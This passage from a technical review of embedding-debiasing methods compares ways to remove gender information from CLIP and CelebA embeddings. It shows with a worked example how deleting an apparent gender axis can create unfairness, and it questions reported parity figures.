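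The table gives results on CelebA. Imbalance compares the shares of women and men among the top 500 search results with their shares in the whole collection, and is zero if they match. The last column gives the lowest AUC for hair colour in any group.

| Method | Gender imbalance | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero the features a linear probe selects | 0.260 | 0.521 |
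| Zero the features that differ most | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove their directions without combining them | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| S&P TopK | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The paper's headline improvement, a factor of up to 3.2, comes from comparing S&P TopK with the second row, a baseline that is worse than leaving the embedding alone. Compared with the unchanged embedding, S&P TopK reduces the imbalance by about 30%, and the methods in two other rows reduce it further. The advantage of S&P TopK is that it keeps the information about hair colour almost intact. It also combines well with BendVLM, a method that edits the search text. BendVLM alone reached 0.019, and the two together reached 0.010.

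Removing one direction probably leaves most of the gender information in place. In the CLIP embeddings that Zhao and colleagues studied, it lowered a linear probe's accuracy for gender only from 94.7% to 92.9%. S&P TopK is therefore a poor way to keep gender private, though it can make search results more balanced.

### Deleting a "gender axis" that only looked separated

An operator who has only an axis plot may simply delete the axis that seems to show gender. Suppose that g is +1 for women and −1 for men, and that t measures how broadly someone smiles. It follows a standard bell curve and is independent of gender. The embedding has two axes:

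first = g + t/2 and second = t + g/2.

A cut at zero on the first axis classifies gender correctly for 98% of faces, so the plot looks convincing. The second axis correlates with smiling at 0.89 and could easily be mistaken for a smile axis.

The operator wants to find the people who smile more broadly than average. With both axes, a linear classifier can do this without error, because

t = (4/3) × (second − first/2).

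The subtraction cancels gender exactly, so the classifier selects half the women and half the men. After the operator deletes the first axis, the classifier can only cut the second axis at zero, where women average half a standard deviation above the cutoff and men half a standard deviation below it. It then selects 69% of women and 31% of men. Deleting the "gender axis" has created a parity gap of 38 percentage points where there was none, and 19% of the predictions are now wrong.

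The table compares this embedding with two others, using the same target and a linear classifier retrained after the deletion.

| Embedding | Parity gap before | Parity gap after deleting the first axis | Accuracy of predicting gender from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (g, t) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (g, t, g) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (g + t/2, t + g/2) | 0 | 38 points | 69% |

In the second row, gender is still fully exposed, but using it would not improve the classifier's predictions. Leakage therefore does not prove that predictions are unfair, but it does limit how much fairness anyone can guarantee. *FairNVT* (2026) states that the parity gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings. With equal numbers of women and men, this distance is 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy of the best possible gender classifier. In the last row, A is 69%, so the limit is 38 points,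 and the smile classifier's parity gap reaches it. A weak probe may make this limit look lower than it is.

*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) suggests cutting the CLIP coordinates that share the most information with gender, to make the embedding relatively neutral. Zhao and colleagues compared this with other edits to the embedding, using photographs of people in 52 occupations. Their measure of the gap between groups was 11.6 with no edit, 10.8 with 60 coordinates cut, 10.2 with 100 coordinates overwritten with neutral values, and 9.9 with five directions removed. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

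Zhao and colleagues call this measure demographic parity, but the figures cannot be percentages calculated with their published formula. The differences in how often a model predicts each of 52 occupations add up to at most 200 percentage points, so their average cannot exceed 3.8. The figures may instead compare how often the model recognises women and men who have the same occupation. Removing five directions reduced a linear probe's accuracy for gender to 67.7% on another collection of faces, but the gap between groups, whatever it measures, shrank by only about a seventh. An operator who edits an embedding to make decisions fairer should retrain the classifier and measure its decisions and errors for each group, because a fall in the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to either.
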